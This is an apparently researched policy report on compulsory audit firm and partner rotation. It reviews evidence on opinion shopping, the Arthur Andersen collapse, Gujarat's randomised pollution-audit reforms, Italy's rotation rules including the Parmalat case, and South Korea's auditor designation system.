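Managers' motives also differ, because a company that changes auditors by choice may be looking for one who will approve doubtful accounts, a practice called opinion shopping. Research that Geiger and Raghunandan summarise suggests that this seldom works. Financially stressed companies changed auditors more often than others, but those that changed were no more likely to lose their going-concern warning than similar companies that stayed. So the early-year failures probably have more to do with the kind of company that changes auditors than with new auditors being lenient.

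A theoretical paper, *The Effects of Auditor Tenure on Fraud and Its Detection*, raises a further difficulty. Publicly known audit failures are limited evidence about tenure, because repeated audits affect how hard the auditor works, and so how much fraud it deters and detects. Managers who think a new auditor will miss things may commit more fraud in its first year. Failures would then rise both because there was more fraud and because the auditor missed more of it, and a count of failures cannot separate the two effects.

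Few countries have had compulsory firm rotation long enough to provide a better test, and one apparent test is misleading. Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues (2009) found no difference between going-concern warnings in Spain from 1991 to 1994, when the law required rotation, and from 1995 to 2000, when it did not. But as Singer and Zhang point out, Spain dropped the rule before any company had to change auditors, so the comparison can at most show how auditors behaved when they expected to be replaced.

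### Grading the audit instead of the accounts

Another way to reduce the selection problem is to judge the auditor's work directly. A risky client may have bad accounts whatever the auditor does, but a reviewer can still see whether the auditor did the right tests. Bell, Causholli and Knechel (2015) obtained one large international firm's internal quality reviews of 265 US audits. The reviewers gave each audit an overall assessment and looked for deficiencies in 55 activities, according to a research summary by IFAC, the global federation of accountancy bodies.

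First-year audits received the lowest assessments, and University of Kentucky's *Have You Kept Your Auditor Too Long* reports that they also took more hours. Together, these findings are better evidence of a learning curve than falling hours alone, because we would expect lazy or lenient new auditors to put in less time.

After the first year, the results depended on the type of client. At privately held companies, audit quality improved quickly, but at very long tenures it fell until it was indistinguishable from the first year. At public companies, it rose slowly throughout and was not significantly better than in the first year until tenure passed 13 years.

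The decline that supporters of rotation worry about therefore appeared among private companies, which rotation laws mostly don't cover. For public companies, a ten-year limit would end every engagement before the audit firm's work became reliably better than in its first year. Bell and colleagues suggest that markets and regulators kept auditors of public companies careful even before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the US law that tightened audit regulation after Enron.

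A sample of 265 audits is small once divided by type of client and length of tenure. That could be why the improvement at public companies became statistically significant only after 13 years, so the result does not show that a new auditor's work stays poor for that long. The reviews all came from one firm, whose reviewers were judging colleagues. Grading the work reduces the selection problem but does not remove it, because new clients may also be harder to audit well.

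### How quickly misstatements come to light

Singer and Zhang's own study measures how long a misstatement lasts by counting the wrong annual reports a company publishes before anyone notices. If someone corrects a wrong quarterly report before the annual one appears, the duration is zero. They counted the auditor's tenure only up to the year the misstatement began, so a long misstatement could not affect the tenure figure.

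Singer and Zhang studied 3,465 misstatements at US companies from 2000 to 2013, leaving out any during which the auditor changed. The average duration was 0.92 where the auditor had served for three years or fewer and 1.49 where it had served for eleven or more. Much of that gap came from differences between the companies, such as size. After Singer and Zhang allowed for these, misstatements were about 9 percent shorter under new auditors, and about 6 percent longer under long-serving ones, than under auditors who had served for four to ten years.

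Each extra year of tenure made a misstatement last about 2 percent longer during the first ten years, after which further tenure had no measurable effect. The link between tenure and duration was about half as strong after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as before. Singer and Zhang conclude that a rotation limit in the United States would have to be shorter than ten years to be effective. But a shorter limit would also put more audits in a firm's first two years with a client, a drawback their measure doesn't capture. The share of audits in those years is a fifth under a ten-year limit and two-fifths under a five-year limit.

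These results could be consistent with the studies in which new auditors did worse, because a new auditor may fail to prevent some errors but end others sooner. Similarly, new partners in Laurion and colleagues' study found more old errors but did not reduce the number of new ones.

The study also covers only misstatements that somebody eventually found. Suppose 100 companies with one misstatement each have long-serving auditors, who find 80 of the misstatements after two years on average, and another 100 have new auditors, who find only the 50 most obvious ones after one year. The new auditors would appear to be twice as quick, although they missed 50 misstatements and the long-serving auditors missed 20. Singer and Zhang acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies that never corrected their accounts, and they did not know whether the auditor, the company or the regulator had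 prompted each correction.

### When Arthur Andersen's clients had to leave

The collapse of Arthur Andersen gave researchers a case close to compulsory firm rotation in the United States. Andersen, Enron's auditor, was one of the world's five largest audit firms. When it failed in 2002, all its clients had to find another auditor, whether their accounts were good or bad. This removes the main source of selection bias, which is that companies with bad accounts choose to change auditors.

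Singer and Zhang found 87 former Andersen clients with misstatements that began in 2000 or 2001 and ended after the company had moved to a new firm. They matched these with 868 misstatements that began in the same quarter at companies of similar size that were audited by the other large firms and had kept their auditor throughout. The Andersen clients' misstatements lasted 2.98 annual reports on average, compared with 3.43 for the others. The gap remained after they controlled for other differences between the companies.

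If a fresh look caused this advantage, it should have been smaller for clients that kept their old auditors. Many Andersen auditors found jobs at other firms, and some clients went with them. Singer and Zhang could not observe which clients had done so, so they scored each client from zero to five on characteristics that earlier research had linked to following the old team. The advantage shrank as the score rose, and they estimated that it would vanish at a score of about four. The benefit therefore seems to have come more from new people than from a new firm, which agrees with the findings on Florida inspectors and with Biswas and colleagues' Australian results.

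Another possible explanation is that, after Enron, the new firms considered every former Andersen client risky and searched its accounts unusually hard. Singer and Zhang tested this by looking separately at clients of the Andersen offices involved in well-known scandals, such as Houston, which had audited Enron. Misstatements at these clients did not end significantly sooner than at other former Andersen clients. But only about 14 of the 87 clients (16 percent) came from those offices, so the test could easily have missed a real difference. Comparing Andersen clients with each other also reveals little about suspicion that applied equally to all of them.

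The Andersen test is still the best evidence in these studies that a new firm can find errors its predecessor left behind. It is weaker evidence about scheduled rotation, because a firm taking over from a respected competitor would have much less reason to distrust the old files.

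## What rotation leaves unchanged when the client still chooses the auditor

Most rotation rules limit how long a firm may audit a company, but the company still chooses and pays the next auditor. The firms that took over Arthur Andersen's clients in 2002 were likewise chosen and paid by the companies they audited.

Suppose ten firms can audit a company and two of them are lenient. The EU's basic rule limits an audit firm to ten years with a client, followed by at least four years away. Managers who want a lenient auditor can therefore alternate between those two firms indefinitely. If a public authority chose the firm at random instead, the company would get a lenient one only a fifth of the time.

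### Opinion shopping under a rotation rule

An unfavourable audit opinion can lower a company's share price, make it harder to raise money and reduce managers' pay. Managers therefore have reasons to look for a more lenient auditor, a practice known as opinion shopping. Some American studies found the practice futile on the grounds that new auditors' first opinions were generally no more favourable than the old auditors' last ones.

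Lennox (2002), in *Opinion Shopping and Audit Committees*, argued that comparing companies' audit opinions before and after they change auditors is a flawed test of opinion shopping. Suppose 100 companies dismiss their auditors, and 30 of them had received an unfavourable opinion the year before. Their businesses have since got worse, so the old auditors would have given 60 unfavourable opinions this year, while the new ones give 40. Changing auditors has reduced the number of unfavourable opinions by 20, although shopping seems to have failed because the number rose from 30 to 40.

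Lennox used data on companies that changed or kept their auditors to predict the opinion each would have received if it had done the opposite. He estimated that opinion shopping motivated 17 percent of auditor dismissals in the United States from 1996 to 1998. The exact share is uncertain because it depends on these predictions. But the dismissals attributed to opinion shopping also came later in the reporting period than others, which is consistent with that motive. Waiting lets managers better guess what the old auditor will conclude and leaves the new auditor less time to find problems.

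The audit committee is supposed to prevent opinion shopping. Lennox found that committees were more likely to disapprove of auditor dismissals motivated by it, so directors seem to notice. However, independent members were more likely to leave committees that had disapproved. Either managers pushed them out or they did not want to be associated with the dismissal, and both explanations suggest that the committee is a weak check on determined managers.

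Some companies that change auditors may honestly believe their own view of the accounts is more accurate than the auditor's. *Shopping for a pretty picture or an accurate one*, from the Smith School of Business, describes research by Hou, Francis and Chen that considers this possibility and looks for opinion shopping within a single audit firm. Managers who seek a friendlier partner in the same firm can avoid the publicity of changing firms.

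Rotation makes opinion shopping harder in one way, since managers who find a lenient auditor cannot keep it for decades. But *The Effects of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Mandatory Audit Firm Retention* describes an argument that compulsory rotation could make shopping worse by disguising the client's intent.

Suppose six of 100 companies dismiss their auditors in a year and one of the six is shopping for a favorable opinion, roughly the share that Lennox estimated. A ten-year limit would force about ten more companies to change auditors, so investors would have to find the one shopper among 16 changes instead of six. Accounting Today's *Increased Audit Competition Leads to Opinion Shopping* reports a study suggesting that rotation could also lead more companies to shop for clean opinions on their internal controls.

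A firm also has a reason to please managers before they hire it. Under a rotation rule, every firm knows when its competitors' clients will need a new auditor, and can start courting them years ahead. In DeAngelo's model, competition on price leaves the winning firm with no profit overall. But if managers would pay an extra 1 a year for a lenient auditor, a firm with that reputation could charge 1 more than its competitors and still win. Over a ten-year term, the extra fees would be worth about 6.8 in present value. The new firm could therefore be compromised before its first audit, and limiting its term does little to prevent that.

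### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best test of changing who chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control. Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report them to the state regulator. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, so the scheme's rules already required firm rotation.

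The audits were still unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories under the old rules paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, less than taking and analysing the samples would usually have cost, so auditors were evidently inventing some of the readings.

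The researchers chose about half of the factories at random for a new system with four changes:

- A random draw decided which auditor a factory had to use.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges rechecked a random 20 percent of the auditor's readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
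- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old rules. Auditors had reported 93 percent of these factories as within the legal limit for particulates (fine dust in the air), but 59 percent of the colleges' readings were over it. Auditors reported 73 percent of the factories as just under the limit (75 to 100 percent of it), while the colleges found only 19 percent in that range.

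Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the limit. The new system cut such false reports by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the factories in the new one, so the improvement did not come only from attracting more honest firms.

Factories also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visits, average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, where a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, reports a 28 percent reduction. A few very dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the gap. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11 standard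 deviations, though they had good reasons to think the high readings were genuine.

Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest factories, where honest reports were most likely to lead to punishment. The share of readings within the limit did not rise significantly. The regulator issued closure warnings or cut off utilities in more than 70 percent of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 percent where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

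### Which of the four changes worked

The experiment cannot fully settle this because the researchers introduced the changes together and had too few factories to test each one separately.

The accuracy bonus probably had an effect of its own. Reported pollution under the new system fell during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second, when the bonus began. It did not jump at the other factories. The researchers did not randomise when the bonus began, so another change that year could have caused the jump.

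Auditors under the new system reported more pollution from the first season, before the bonus existed, so random assignment, central payment and rechecks must together have had some effect. The rechecks may also have had an effect of their own. Auditors whose readings the colleges had recently checked at a factory under the old rules became more accurate at such factories, presumably because they realised that someone might check them there too. Duflo and colleagues call this evidence tentative.

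Higher pay alone is an unlikely explanation. Taking and analysing the samples cost roughly 26,000 rupees more than inventing the readings, so an auditor could have kept the higher fee and still made up the results. Assigning auditors to factories and paying them centrally removed a reason to lie but did not motivate them to do the work. Rechecks alone would also have been a weak deterrent, because an auditor who needed factories to hire it would still have gained from a reputation for leniency.

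The researchers also assigned auditors anew each year, so many factories probably got a new auditor in the second year. The change of auditor may explain some of the improvement. However, the old scheme's three-year limit had not produced honest reports, which suggests that rotation alone was not enough. This is weaker evidence that rotation had no effect, because nobody compared the old scheme with one that had no limit, and the authorities may not have enforced the limit strictly.

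Results might also fade after two years, particularly if the colleges began to collude with the auditors they checked. Company audits are harder to recheck because, while a second team can measure the same chimney ten days later, it has no similar way to test whether a bank was right to expect a borrower to repay.

Gujarat adopted part of the package across the state in 2015. According to J-PAL, software now assigns auditors at random, so neither the auditors nor the regulator can influence the choice. Factories still pay for their audits, but at a fixed price.

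### Remedies that leave the client in charge

Legislators and regulators have other ways to limit managers' influence over auditors, and most leave the company with more control than Gujarat's system does.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Firm rotation | The company, from the firms still eligible | The company |
| Compulsory tendering | The company, which may keep the old firm | The company |
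| Joint audit | The company, which picks both firms | The company |
| Hong Kong's 2026 guidance | Shareholders, though the board can fill a vacancy until the next annual meeting | The company |
| Inspection by a regulator | The company | The company |
| Gujarat's experiment | A random draw | A central pool, at a fixed fee |
| Gujarat since 2015 | A random draw by software | The factory, at a fixed cost |

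Compulsory tendering avoids the waste of replacing a good auditor that knows the company well. But an incumbent that hopes to win again still has to please the client in its final year. In the earlier example, the incumbent has already paid the start-up cost of 16 that a competitor would have to recover, so winning again is worth about 16. Even with a 50 percent chance of winning, it has an expected 8 at stake when it signs its last report, compared with zero under firm rotation.

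The company also has to run the tender. *Switching costs*, by the Competition Commission, then the UK's competition authority, lists the staff time needed to run a tender and brief a new auditor, and the difficulty of fitting a change into the annual reporting cycle. It is not evidence about audit quality.

Tendering does not necessarily stop opinion shopping either. Beattie, an accounting researcher, described a British market in which companies invited tenders, renegotiated fees aggressively and shopped for opinions, while audit firms bid below cost. Between 1987 and 1991, companies changed auditors more often, but the market became more concentrated. Beattie warned that it is difficult to say what caused what.

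In a joint audit, two firms divide the work, review each other's part and sign one report. France has required joint audits since 1966. A company can replace one firm while the other stays, which preserves some knowledge of the client. Managers who want to hide an error have to persuade both firms. If each firm has an independent 80 percent chance of reporting an error that both know about, the chance that at least one reports it is 96 percent.

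The gain from a joint audit is probably smaller in practice. The firm that did not audit a subsidiary may see only a summary of the other's work, and both firms want the same managers to reappoint them. A joint audit also takes about 10 percent more time, mostly from senior staff. London Economics, a consultancy, found that the two least concentrated audit markets in Europe were France and Denmark, which both had joint audits. That is some evidence that joint audits give companies more firms to choose from, but not that the audits are better.

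Hong Kong has tried to strengthen the shareholders' vote. Its audit regulator, the AFRC, warned in *Upholding trust in capital markets* that companies could misuse a rule that lets the board replace an auditor who resigns without holding a vote. Managers could press the auditor to resign shortly before the accounts are due, then appoint a replacement themselves. The Straits Times' *Hong Kong exchange tightens rules to avoid auditor shopping* (2026) reports that, in a review by the securities regulator, auditors at 89 companies had resigned within four months of the deadline for annual results, and 66 of them cited disagreements over fees.

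In April 2026, Hong Kong's stock exchange (HKEX) updated the guidance in its *Core shareholder protection standards* (2022). A company that asks or pressures its auditor to resign may now be treated as having removed the auditor, which requires a shareholder vote. Pressing for a much lower fee than the one already agreed, for example by using a competitor's quote, can count as such pressure. Companies must also give shareholders an estimated audit fee before the vote, and the final fee should not differ much from it unless circumstances change.

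The Straits Times reported that companies can now appoint or remove auditors only at general meetings, but HKEX still allows the board to fill a genuine vacancy until the next annual meeting. The guidance is too recent for there to be good evidence of its effect. A vote also does little if the managers control the shares, since a founder with 60 percent of the votes can remove an auditor without anyone else's support. The main drawback is delay, because a company that changes auditors late may miss its deadline for audited accounts, and the exchange then suspends trading in its shares.

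Inspection lets the client keep choosing its auditor but makes a lenient audit riskier. The Gujarat rechecks are the most direct evidence for this, and they agree with Winn's finding that American auditors kept up their effort before a partner rotation when they expected an inspection. The regulator has to pay for skilled inspectors, who usually arrive after the audit firm has issued its opinion. Inspection can counteract managers' preference for a lenient firm only if the penalties are large enough. AFRC's *Guidance Notes on Change of Auditors* describes a targeted approach in which the regulator follows up auditor changes near the end of a company's reporting period.

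### When a new reviewer is enough

A new reviewer can help with problems that come from the old reviewer's history with the client, such as friendship with the managers or reluctance to admit last year's mistake. This can work even if the client picks the successor, as long as the successor is willing to object. Florida's restaurant inspections suggest that a new reviewer can also help when the client has no say in the choice.

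Rotation also limits the outgoing auditor's stake in the client, but managers can still choose a lenient successor, and audit firms can still try to be that successor. To prevent this, someone other than the managers has to control the choice. Money can also matter more than familiarity, as it did in the factory audits that Short and colleagues studied.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. If a public fund paid the fee but managers still picked the firm, a lenient firm would still win more work. The company could pay the bill without gaining much influence over the result if an authority picked the firm and fixed the fee. Gujarat's current system follows this reasoning, although the experiment tested central payment rather than the version the state adopted.

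Taking the choice away from managers also loses their knowledge of which auditor suits the company. A random draw could send a firm with little banking experience to audit a bank. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments should last longer than a year where auditors need time to learn a client's books, as they do in financial audits. South Korea's designated auditors, for example, serve for three years.

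## Italy's experience with compulsory firm rotation since 1975

Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, but lets them choose the next firm. No other country has applied such a rule to listed companies in general for so long. Canada introduced rotation for its banks' auditors after the Home Bank failed in 1923 and dropped it in 1991. But each bank had two audit firms and had to replace only one at a time, according to *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), a study by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency.

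### From three short terms to one long one

Italy's 1975 decree at first applied only to the largest listed companies and reached the rest in the mid-1980s, so Italy's experience is shorter than the date suggests. Companies appointed an audit firm for three years and could renew twice. After nine years they had to change firms, and by 2003 the law barred the old firm from returning for at least three years. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016) observed in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* that most listed companies kept their auditor for the full nine years.

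The rule guaranteed an audit firm's fees within each three-year term and limited the firm to three terms, so the fees that managers could threaten to withhold fell in steps. Suppose the audit brings the firm a surplus of 2 a year, as in the earlier example. At the end of its third year, a firm that annoyed the managers could lose six more years of surplus, worth about 8.7. At the end of the sixth, it could lose three years, worth about 5. From the seventh year it had nothing to lose, because its remaining fees were guaranteed and it could not serve a fourth term. If DeAngelo's model is right, Italian auditors should have become more willing to object quite suddenly in year seven.

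In 2003 Italy was considering a six-year limit for audit firms and had therefore set partner rotation aside. In 2006 legislators instead kept the nine-year appointment but abolished renewals. After the scandals at Enron and the Italian dairy group Parmalat, they also limited engagement partners to six years, a limit they raised to seven in 2013. An audit firm that leaves must now wait four years before returning.

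### What a rule for every listed company cannot show

The rule covered all listed companies, so researchers have no comparison group of similar Italian companies without it. Unlisted companies are usually smaller and have fewer outside investors watching them, and foreign companies operate under different laws. On one index of how likely auditors are to be sued, Italy scores 6.22, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15.

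Researchers have compared the years in which Italian companies change auditors with the years in which they don't, or the start of a firm's term with the end. Both comparisons miss any effect that is the same in every year. If knowing that another firm would replace them led all Italian auditors to let through half as many errors in every year of their terms, neither comparison would show the improvement.

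Italy should still be a good place for rotation to show benefits. Its stock market is small, and the largest audit firms audit about nine in ten listed companies. Gietzmann and Sen's model favours rotation under these conditions. Auditors are allowed to sell few other services to listed clients, so the hope of consulting work should influence them less than elsewhere. If rotation does little good in Italy, it would probably not do more in a large market where auditors fear lawsuits.

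### More work for a lower fee

Researchers at SDA Bocconi, a business school in Milan, published an early review of the rule, which they updated in 2004. Cameran and Merlotti report in *The Audit firm rotation rule* that the review concluded rotation seemed to raise costs, concentrate more work in the largest firms and harm audit quality, most noticeably just after a change, while the stock market did not react to it. According to Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, the stock market regulator was more likely to caution audit firms in their first year with a company than in any other. Massimo Livatino, one of the researchers, thought that rotating partners within a firm might work better.

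The regulator, Consob, was more positive. It told GAO that rotation gave the appearance of independence, which it considered very important for investor confidence. But it said that companies used the three-year renewals to press for lower fees, and it worried that audit firms could not maintain adequate audits as their income fell. Consob questioned the data, methods and conclusions of Italian research, probably the Bocconi review, that warned of threats to audit quality. GAO read its executive summary and also had doubts about the data and methods.

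Consob's disciplinary record gives the review some support. Between 1992 and 2004, 58 percent of its measures against audit partners concerned the first three years of an engagement, according to a 2013 draft of Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's paper. Only 39 percent of the accounts in their sample came from those years. If that share holds for listed companies generally, Consob was about twice as likely to punish a partner for a first-term audit as for a later one. Because most Italian companies kept their auditor for nine years, quarrels between auditors and risky clients are a less likely explanation than in the American studies. Some of the difference could come from newly listed companies, which also start with a new auditor.

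In *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?* (2015), Cameran, Francis and colleagues found that new auditors charged 16 percent less in the first year although they worked 17 percent more hours, so they earned about 28 percent less per hour. Their later fees were unusually high and more than made up for the discount, as DeAngelo's account of lowballing predicts.

These figures give a rough estimate of how much an Italian auditor would lose if a client left. If a normal year's audit costs the firm 100, the first costs 117. Suppose the first fee is 16 percent below the later ones and competition leaves no overall profit over nine years. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the later fee is then about 105, and the firm has about 28 at stake after its first audit, little more than a quarter of a year's fee. In the earlier example with a ten-year limit, the stake was more than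 one and a half years' fees. Fear of losing the client may therefore be a weaker motive in Italy than that example implied. However, an antitrust investigation in 2000 found evidence that the big Italian audit firms had colluded on fees, which would raise both the later fees and the stake.

Consob's worry about falling fees is consistent with the finding that fees rose after the first year. Fees can fall across the market while each new auditor still charges less in the first year and more later.

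Cameran, Francis and colleagues also found that the quality of audited profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, and concluded that the Italian evidence does not support compulsory rotation. Their results are more reassuring about the end of the term. Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio (2020) found in *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* that fees and effort were higher before a compulsory change. Departing Italian firms do not seem to have moved their attention elsewhere, whereas 59 percent of the larger American audit firms in GAO's survey said they would probably move their best staff.

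### More cautious accounts in the last three years

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta tested whether auditors became stricter once they could no longer win a renewal. Their draft covers 1,184 annual accounts of 171 non-financial companies listed in Milan between 1985 and 2004, all audited by the largest international firms.

They measured unusual changes in working capital, which is mainly stock and unpaid customer bills minus what the company owes its suppliers. If sales rise from 100 million to 110 million euros, working capital of 20 million should grow to about 22 million. If it reaches 25 million instead, the extra 3 million may mean that managers have overvalued the stock or recorded sales too early.

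On average, this measure was lower by 1.2 percent of sales in the third three-year term than in the first, or 1.2 million euros for a company with sales of 100 million. In a second test, on 784 accounts, companies recognised losses sooner in the last term. Share prices also followed reported profits more closely, which suggests that investors trusted the figures more.

The timing fits the sudden change that the renewal system should produce. But auditors also know the client better by year seven, and Horton and colleagues point out that the study cannot separate the effect of learning from that of the approaching departure. Auditors usually learn fastest at the beginning, yet a simple comparison found no significant difference between the first and second terms. This favours the approaching departure as the explanation, but only weakly, since a small improvement could have gone undetected.

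More cautious accounts are not necessarily more accurate, either. If an auditor makes a company set aside far too much for bad debts, its accounts will be cautious but will mislead investors about profit. The sample also left out companies that had not gone through a compulsory change, so it provides little evidence about companies that dropped an auditor after three or six years, where pressure over renewal may have been strongest.

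Since 2006 audit appointments in Italy have not been renewable, so managers can no longer withhold renewal from an auditor. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta expected this to improve audits in the early years of an engagement, but their data end before the change.

### Parmalat's old auditor

A company could obey the rotation rule and still keep its old auditor in part of the business. Grant Thornton audited the Parmalat group until 1999, when the rule forced a change and Deloitte took over as group auditor. Grant Thornton continued to audit some subsidiaries, including Bonlat in the Cayman Islands. In December 2003, Bank of America announced that an account in which Bonlat claimed to hold almost 4 billion euros did not exist, and Parmalat collapsed within days.

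Parmalat's new group auditor took over the consolidated accounts, but the old firm kept auditing the subsidiary that claimed to hold the cash. A group auditor that relies on another firm's report on a subsidiary does not examine that subsidiary afresh, so managers who want to hide something have a reason to move it into a company that the old auditor still checks.

Rotating Bonlat's auditor might not have exposed the fraud, because the letter confirming the bank balance was forged and a new firm could have believed it too. But a new firm would have had no earlier approval to defend and might have contacted the bank differently. A rotation limit covering the whole group would have forced the managers to deceive a second firm about the cash itself.

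The later limit on partner tenure would not have closed this gap, because a new lead partner at Deloitte would still have received Grant Thornton's report on Bonlat.

### When the partner and the firm both have to change

The 2006 reform allowed researchers to study both partner and firm rotation in one country. Horton and colleagues used 1,100 yearly accounts of 227 companies from 2006 to 2012, leaving out years with voluntary changes. The sample includes 150 compulsory changes of partner, 76 of them because the whole firm had to leave.

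A new firm always brings a new partner, so the researchers had to separate the two effects. In simplified form, their equation is:

unusual accounting = a × (new partner) + b × (new firm) + other factors

The effect is a when only the partner changes and a + b when the firm changes as well, so b is the additional effect of changing the firm. Negative values mean better accounts.

Three measures clearly improved after a new partner arrived. Unusual working capital was 36 percent lower than its average, and two other measures, based on accruals and on revenue, were each 26 percent lower. A new firm brought no further improvement in any of them and made unusual working capital significantly worse. When Horton and colleagues compared only the year of the change with the year before, the gains from a new partner were similar, but a new firm had no significant effect.

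The simplest explanation is that a new firm brings the benefit of a new partner, but its inexperience with the client cancels that benefit. This would support rotating partners but not firms. Horton and colleagues also suggest that the partner's successor may be more careful because another firm will later see the work. In that case, ending firm rotation would also remove the benefit of changing partners.

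Results from abroad partly fit the second explanation. Gipper and colleagues in the United States, and Biswas and colleagues in Australia, found no improvement on average after compulsory partner changes, and neither country limits how long the firm can stay. But Lennox, Wu and Zhang found more audit adjustments around partner changes in China, where the partners handed over to colleagues.

The timing of the Italian reform is another possible explanation. Forty of the 150 partner changes took place in 2006, because the new limit applied at once to partners who had already served six years or more. Some had probably been with their clients for much longer than the five-year limits in the United States and Australia allow. Ending such long relationships may help more than replacing a partner after five years, which would be consistent with the decline that Carey and Simnett found after the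 seventh year.

### Why the Italian results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from studying different years of the auditor's term. One study can correctly find weak audits in the first three years while another correctly finds improvement in the last three. In *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality*, Corbella, Florio and colleagues (2012) controlled for audit fees to separate the effect of rotation from that of low fees. According to Horton and colleagues, the version published in 2015 found no significant change in quality in the year of rotation or the year before, which does not rule out effects later in the term.

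The studies also measure accounting quality differently. Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta kept the plus or minus sign on unusual working capital, so lower figures meant more cautious accounts. In their main tests, Horton and colleagues ignored the sign and measured only how far the accounts were from normal. Suppose one company's figure is 4 percent too high and another's is 4 percent too low, and new partners reduce both errors to 1 percent. The signed average stays at zero, while the unsigned average falls from 4 to 1 percent. If every company instead moved from 2 percent too high to 2 percent too low, the signed average would fall by 4 percentage points and the unsigned average would stay at 2 percent.

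When Horton and colleagues distinguished inflated profits from understated ones, they found that a change of audit firm reduced inflated profits between 1993 and 2005, but that this effect reversed from 2006 to 2012. They also found some evidence that accounts improved in the year before a compulsory change in the earlier period, but not in the later one. Abolishing the renewals could explain this second difference, because a firm guaranteed nine years has no reason to be more lenient in its third year than in its ninth. But Italian listed companies adopted international accounting standards in 2005, and the financial crisis began soon afterwards, so the rule change is only one possible cause.

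Horton and colleagues also had few firm changes to study, with 63 in their main sample for 1993 to 2004 and 76 in the later one. A study with so few could easily miss a modest benefit or harm, so their failure to find an improvement is weaker evidence than the large number of yearly accounts suggests.

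## South Korea's repeal and return of compulsory rotation

In 2006, South Korea adopted a rule like Italy's, but dropped it a few years later. It then brought back compulsory rotation in a new version, under which companies cannot choose their own auditor for part of the time.

### The six-year limit

Financial scandals led Korean legislators to require partner rotation from 2000 and firm rotation from 2006, according to *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* (Choi, Lim and Mali, 2017). An audit firm could serve a client for up to six years, three fewer than in Italy. The firm rotation requirement ended in 2010, shortly before listed companies had to adopt international accounting standards, when a forced change of auditor would have been especially awkward. Research on the rule gives little reason to think its repeal was a mistake.

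Kwon, Lim and Simnett (2014) had unusually good data for *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality*, because Korean companies disclosed both the fee and the hours for each audit. They compared audits after a compulsory change of firm with audits by long-serving firms before 2006, and with audits after a voluntary change. Discretionary accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison. Fees after a compulsory change were higher than before the rule, but lower than the fees continuing clients paid in the same years. Fees and hours also rose at companies that had not been required to change firms.

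DeAngelo's model predicts this pattern of fees. With a six-year limit, the fees in the earlier example rise from 4 to about 6.6 for the first audit and from 10 to about 12.6 for later ones, so all clients pay more and new clients still pay less than existing ones.

The model does not explain why auditors also worked longer for clients they kept. They may have wanted their files in good order for a successor. Kwon and colleagues compared different periods, so other changes in Korean auditing could also have added hours. In *Departing and Incoming Auditor Incentives, and Auditor-Client Misalignment under Mandatory Auditor Rotation*, Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2013) found no evidence that departing auditors cleaned up the accounts or that new ones found more problems, which makes the successor explanation less likely.

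*Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, a Korean paper that shares its title with Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta's Italian study, is more favourable to rotation. It compares auditors who took over because of the rule with auditors whom companies hired voluntarily. Those who took over because of the rule were more likely to give a distressed company its first going-concern warning, and their clients had lower discretionary accruals. Both groups were new to their clients, so the result suggests that companies changing firms by choice get more lenient auditors. It does not show whether the old firm would have done better than either. Choi and colleagues found that audit quality was lower under firm rotation than under partner rotation, and that longer tenure generally improved it.

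### Daewoo Shipbuilding and the 2017 law

In 2015 an accounting scandal broke at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering, one of the country's largest shipbuilders. Shipbuilders usually record profit as the work proceeds, so the figures depend heavily on managers' estimates of the total cost. Suppose a ship sells for 100 and the managers expect it to cost 90. Once they have spent 45, they record 5, half the expected profit. If the ship will really cost 120, they should record the whole loss of 20 immediately. The auditor has to decide whether to believe the managers' estimate.

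The scandal came five years after the repeal, so it is weak evidence of whether the old rule would have prevented it. Still, it persuaded legislators that companies had too much influence over their auditors. Asia Business Daily's *Conflicts Arise Over Periodic Auditor Appointment System* reports that a roundtable speaker called designation a last resort after repeated frauds, mainly in shipbuilding and construction.

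Parliament rewrote the External Audit Act in 2017. Under the new law, a company that has chosen its own auditor for six consecutive years must let the authorities choose its auditor for the next three. Koreans call this arrangement "6+3". The law took effect in November 2018, as Lee reports in *Accounting Firms' Divergent Views on the Relaxation of the Periodic Auditor Appointment*, and the first auditors under the three-year rule started with the 2020 accounts.

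### How designation works

The Securities and Futures Commission, part of the country's financial regulator, designates auditors either periodically or for cause, and the Financial Supervisory Service (FSS) runs the process. Periodic designation follows the 6+3 calendar and covers large unlisted companies whose owners also manage them, as well as listed companies except those on KONEX, a small market. Designation for cause applies when the authorities see a particular need for an independent audit, for example because a company is about to list or has made operating losses for three years.

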